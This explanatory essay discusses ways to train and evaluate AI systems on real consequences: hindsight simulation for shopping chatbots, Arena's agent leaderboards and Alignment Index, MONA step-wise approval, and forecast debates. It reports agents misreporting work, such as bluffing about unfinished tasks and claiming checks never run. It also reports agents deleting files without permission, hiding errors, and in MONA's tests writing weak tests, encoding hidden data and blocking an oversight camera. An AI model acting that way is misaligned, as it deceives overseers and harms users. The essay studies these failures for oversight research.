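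Two hundred people then each tried one of two trained chatbots. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once buyers learned the outcome, while ratings of the one trained with hindsight barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The average score was −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

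An Arena-style contest would have missed this difference. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, people would prefer the better chatbot about 49% of the time when voting on the spot and about 71% of the time when voting after the outcome. However, the researchers had given these people a requirement to shop for, and the outcome was a message on a screen, not the experience of living with the television.

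### When the simulation is wrong or incomplete

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because it can work without reading the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Their results give this some support, since replacing the large simulator with a much smaller one reduced the score only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the simulator's task in the shop was easy, because it had to say whether a product had a certain feature and the answer was in a table.

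Predicting a plan's result is much harder, and prediction errors can favour a bad plan even if nobody exaggerates. In the factory example, suppose a simulator built on data from new machines predicts that skipping maintenance (plan X) will later lose 2 points instead of 10, and that replacing the worn part (plan Y) will later gain 1 instead of 5. X then appears to be worth +1 and Y 0, so X wins again. Training against this simulator would favour whatever plans it overrates, much as training against a reward model favours answers the reward model overrates.

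The judge may also learn too little from an accurate outcome. In one of the researchers' own examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines, at $950 and $770, had them, and it wasn't specified whether a third, at $584, did. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the $584 machine as a suitable, affordable choice. The one trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine, calling it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust, so had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81 under the scoring rule, even though the customer had paid $180 more than necessary.

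In that case, Liang and colleagues told the judge only part of the outcome. They also tested a version that revealed everything about all the products. That fixes the dishwasher problem, but only because the shop has a complete list of alternatives, and nobody has such a list for the advice a chatbot could have given. Even complete information doesn't help if the person misreads it, as with the users in *Who's in Charge?* who acted on a false belief and still held it afterwards.

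The researchers accept that a single simulated answer may be too simple for events that unfold in many stages. They suggest simulations that adapt to the situation and to each user, since the same outcome can be worth more to one person than to another.

### Recording what users do

Real consequences start to appear while people are still working with a system. In June 2026 Arena introduced Agent Arena, a leaderboard that does without pairwise votes and instead records what happens as users give agents real tasks. It began with five signals:

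| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Who or what supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task is "approve" | The user |
| Praise against complaint | The user praises more often than they complain | The user |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | The user |
| Bash recovery | After a command fails, the agent soon gets one to work | The computer |
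| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | The computer |

In one week, agents on the site handled 160,480 tasks and issued about 936,000 commands through Bash, a program that runs typed instructions. Writing code was the largest category of task, at 17.5%.

Each session has only one agent, so nobody compares two outputs. Instead, Arena assigns a model to each session at random, as in a medical trial, and compares results across sessions. If users picked the model themselves, they might save their hardest tasks for the strongest one, which would make it look worse than it is. For each signal, a model's "net improvement" is the average result of its sessions minus the average result expected if every model were equally likely to be assigned. The overall score is the average of the net improvements across signals.

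Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of their sessions. If each is equally likely to be drawn, the average is 50%, so their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 points. If the best model instead gets 80% of the sessions and the others 10% each, the plain average rises to 57%, and the best model seems to add only 3 points. Arena corrects for this by giving more weight to sessions with models it draws less often. It also gives more weight to recent sessions. The same method could measure other parts of an agent, such as its tools or instructions, by drawing those at random too.

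Behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide than a vote. Three of the five signals still depend on the user's opinion during the session, so flattery could raise them as it raised ChatGPT's ratings. Flattery can't change what the computer records, but those records can also mislead. According to its changelog, Arena has already had to redefine two signals because they rewarded the wrong thing.

Steerability originally measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a correction, so an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it would score 0. Since 30 September, the signal has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so getting things right the first time counts. Bash recovery had the same fault, because it excluded sessions without errors. On 12 October Arena replaced it with Bash reliability, which counts failures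 per command. A model now classifies the failures, because the old rules had flagged correct tests as errors and missed some errors hidden by chained commands. The agent in Lang and colleagues' example gained credit by hiding error messages in much the same way.

A larger revision followed on 18 November. In August, Arena (2026) had listed Claude Opus 5 first with a net improvement of 12.19%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 10.86%. After the revision, the leaderboards show an index in points, with separate rankings for coding, knowledge work and chat. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines four signals: task completion, praise against complaint, steerability and Bash reliability. On 22 November it covered 69 models and just over a million sessions:

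| Model | Coding Index | Task completion alone | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |

Fable leads Opus by 107 points on the index but by only 4 on task completion, so most of its lead must come from the other three signals. People may have good reason to value an agent that takes correction well and makes few errors along the way. But someone who only wants the finished program would find the two agents much closer than their index scores.

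All of these signals end with the session. If an agent writes a payment page with a security flaw, and the user tries the page, approves it and leaves, Arena records a success. Users downloaded more than 50,000 files in one week, which shows that they wanted the files but doesn't show how well the files worked later. For some tasks, Arena could in principle follow the results for longer. Since August, users have been able to connect their code repositories to the agent, so Arena could check whether a change was still in place a month later. None of the four signals in the Coding Index includes such a check.

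### Failures the user doesn't notice

Users can't correct a failure they don't see. Arena found that agents given several tasks usually finished them all, but sometimes left one unfinished and presented the job as complete. Arena calls this bluffing. The Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, checks the records of agents' work for such cases. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.

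The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the top scorers. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

Like Arena's factuality leaderboard, the index helps evaluate what has already happened. This also matters for later outcomes, because a skipped test is often why a program fails a month later. But an agent can do everything it claims, with full permission, and still carry out a bad plan.

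The number of sessions also limits how well the index can measure rare failures. Ninety thousand sessions average about 3,300 per model. A failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions would turn up about three times, which is too few to distinguish a model with that failure rate from one that fails half as often. Deleting someone's only copy of a file may be both that rare and serious enough to matter more than hundreds of small errors.

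### Rewarding one step at a time

When rewards depend on outcomes, training reinforces every earlier step that led to a good-looking outcome, including steps that only made it look good. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with strict tests and 95% of the time with weak ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore teaches the model to write weak tests, even though nobody would have approved of them.

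In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues propose to cut the link between a step and the rewards that come after it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system trains on the reward for each step alone:

$$r = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the step's immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the judge's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system learns to look only one step ahead and relies on the judge for foresight. In the example, if the judge gives strict tests 8 points and weak ones 3, the model learns to write strict tests, because passing weak tests easily later adds nothing to the reward for writing them.

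The system therefore gains nothing from a plan that the judge doesn't understand. A strange first step that would help ten steps later earns no extra approval and probably loses some. The judge doesn't need to detect the hidden plan as long as they don't reward steps that seem pointless.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then a program, as above. In another, it summarised a loan application without certain sensitive details and then decided on the loan. In the third, an agent in a grid world pushed boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after one box. Ordinary training produced tests that were easy to pass, summaries that encoded the sensitive details, and an agent that blocked the camera. MONA prevented all three behaviours, although its judges had no extra information.

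The drawback is that the system also can't learn good plans that the judge fails to appreciate. TD-Gammon could improve on the experts' backgammon openings because it learned from real results. If those experts' approval had guided each move, it would probably have learned their mistake. The loss should be small in tasks where people already know what good progress looks like, such as most routine programming, and large where a system might discover something new. Systems trained with MONA also miss out on the measured reward that tricks would have brought, so a developer who compares only that reward will think MONA is the worse method.

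Single-step tricks remain possible. *MONA* presents this as a trade-off in which developers accept single-step reward hacking because it is easier to deal with than the multi-step kind. A false promise about a television is a single-step trick, and a persuasive system can still use it to win approval, because approval is a foresight value. MONA also doesn't help the factory manager if they don't know that skipping maintenance leads to breakdowns. They would approve plan X as a sensible step, and the system would learn to propose it.

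### Arguing about the future

An opponent could warn the manager about the breakdown before the verdict. Irving and colleagues left predictions as an open problem for debate, but some forecasts rest on facts that the judge can check today. Suppose Alice proposes plan X, and Bob points to the factory's records, which show that 30 of 40 machines that missed their maintenance broke down within a year. Alice can reply that those machines were older, and the manager can look up their ages. The records serve the same purpose as the verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates.

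If no such records exist, the manager could ask both sides for probabilities and compare them with what happens. Suppose Alice gives each machine a 20% chance of breaking down and Bob gives it 80%. One breakdown is four times as likely under Bob's forecast as under Alice's, which is only mild evidence that Bob forecasts better. If breakdowns are independent and eight of ten machines break down, that result is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely under Bob's forecast as under Alice's.

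Keeping score therefore works for decisions that recur often and produce results quickly, such as maintenance, deliveries or stock orders. A company deciding whether to merge with a rival gets one result, years later, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. Even recurring decisions take time to produce results, so keeping score is a better way to decide whom to trust than to supply thousands of verdicts for training.

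Asking for an early sign could shorten the wait. If Bob says that vibration will exceed a safe limit within a month, the manager can check before much harm is done. A dishonest contestant would prefer signs that are vague or appear late, so the rules would have to let the opponent demand a specific one. A plan can still seem to work for months and then fail.

No experiment has shown how well this works with AI debaters and human judges. The chess games with dishonest advisers come closest, because the advice was about future moves. Researchers could run a more direct test with past decisions whose results they know but the judges and debaters don't. That would be hard to arrange with models whose training data may include those results.

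### Choosing between the remedies

The four approaches differ mainly in where their knowledge of the future comes from:

| Approach | Source of knowledge about consequences | How far ahead it reaches | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes | A simulator | As far as the simulation is reliable | Better purchases in a test with 200 people | Harm that the simulator leaves out or the judge doesn't recognise |
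| Users' behaviour | Events during real work | The end of the session | Rankings from over a million sessions, not checked against later results | Users approve of work that fails later |
| Step-by-step approval | The judge's own foresight | As far as the judge can see | Prevented multi-step tricks in three small settings | Loses good plans that the judge doesn't understand |
| Debated predictions | Records and past forecasts | As far as similar cases exist | No direct test | Decisions without precedent |

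A simulated outcome seems best for shopping advice, because the important facts are easy to look up and the customer soon knows whether the purchase was right. Judging by users' behaviour suits tasks that succeed or fail within an hour. Step-by-step approval is more attractive when an agent works for days and could interfere with the measurements that decide its reward.

Hindsight is hard to combine with step-by-step approval because it corrects the judge by letting later outcomes affect the reward. MONA, which uses step-by-step approval, keeps those outcomes out of the reward because a system that trains on them may learn to manipulate how they look to the judge. For example, an agent that has learned to block a camera will look just as good in hindsight if the judge relies on the recording.

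A developer could instead use outcomes to teach the judges. People who approve an agent's steps could study how earlier projects turned out, which would help them foresee the results of new steps. The outcome of the agent's own project would not directly affect its reward. This brings back a weaker form of the same danger, because an agent that had made earlier projects look more successful than they were would have misled its judges. The judges should therefore study outcomes from checks that the agent couldn't influence, such as an independent inspection of the machines a year later.
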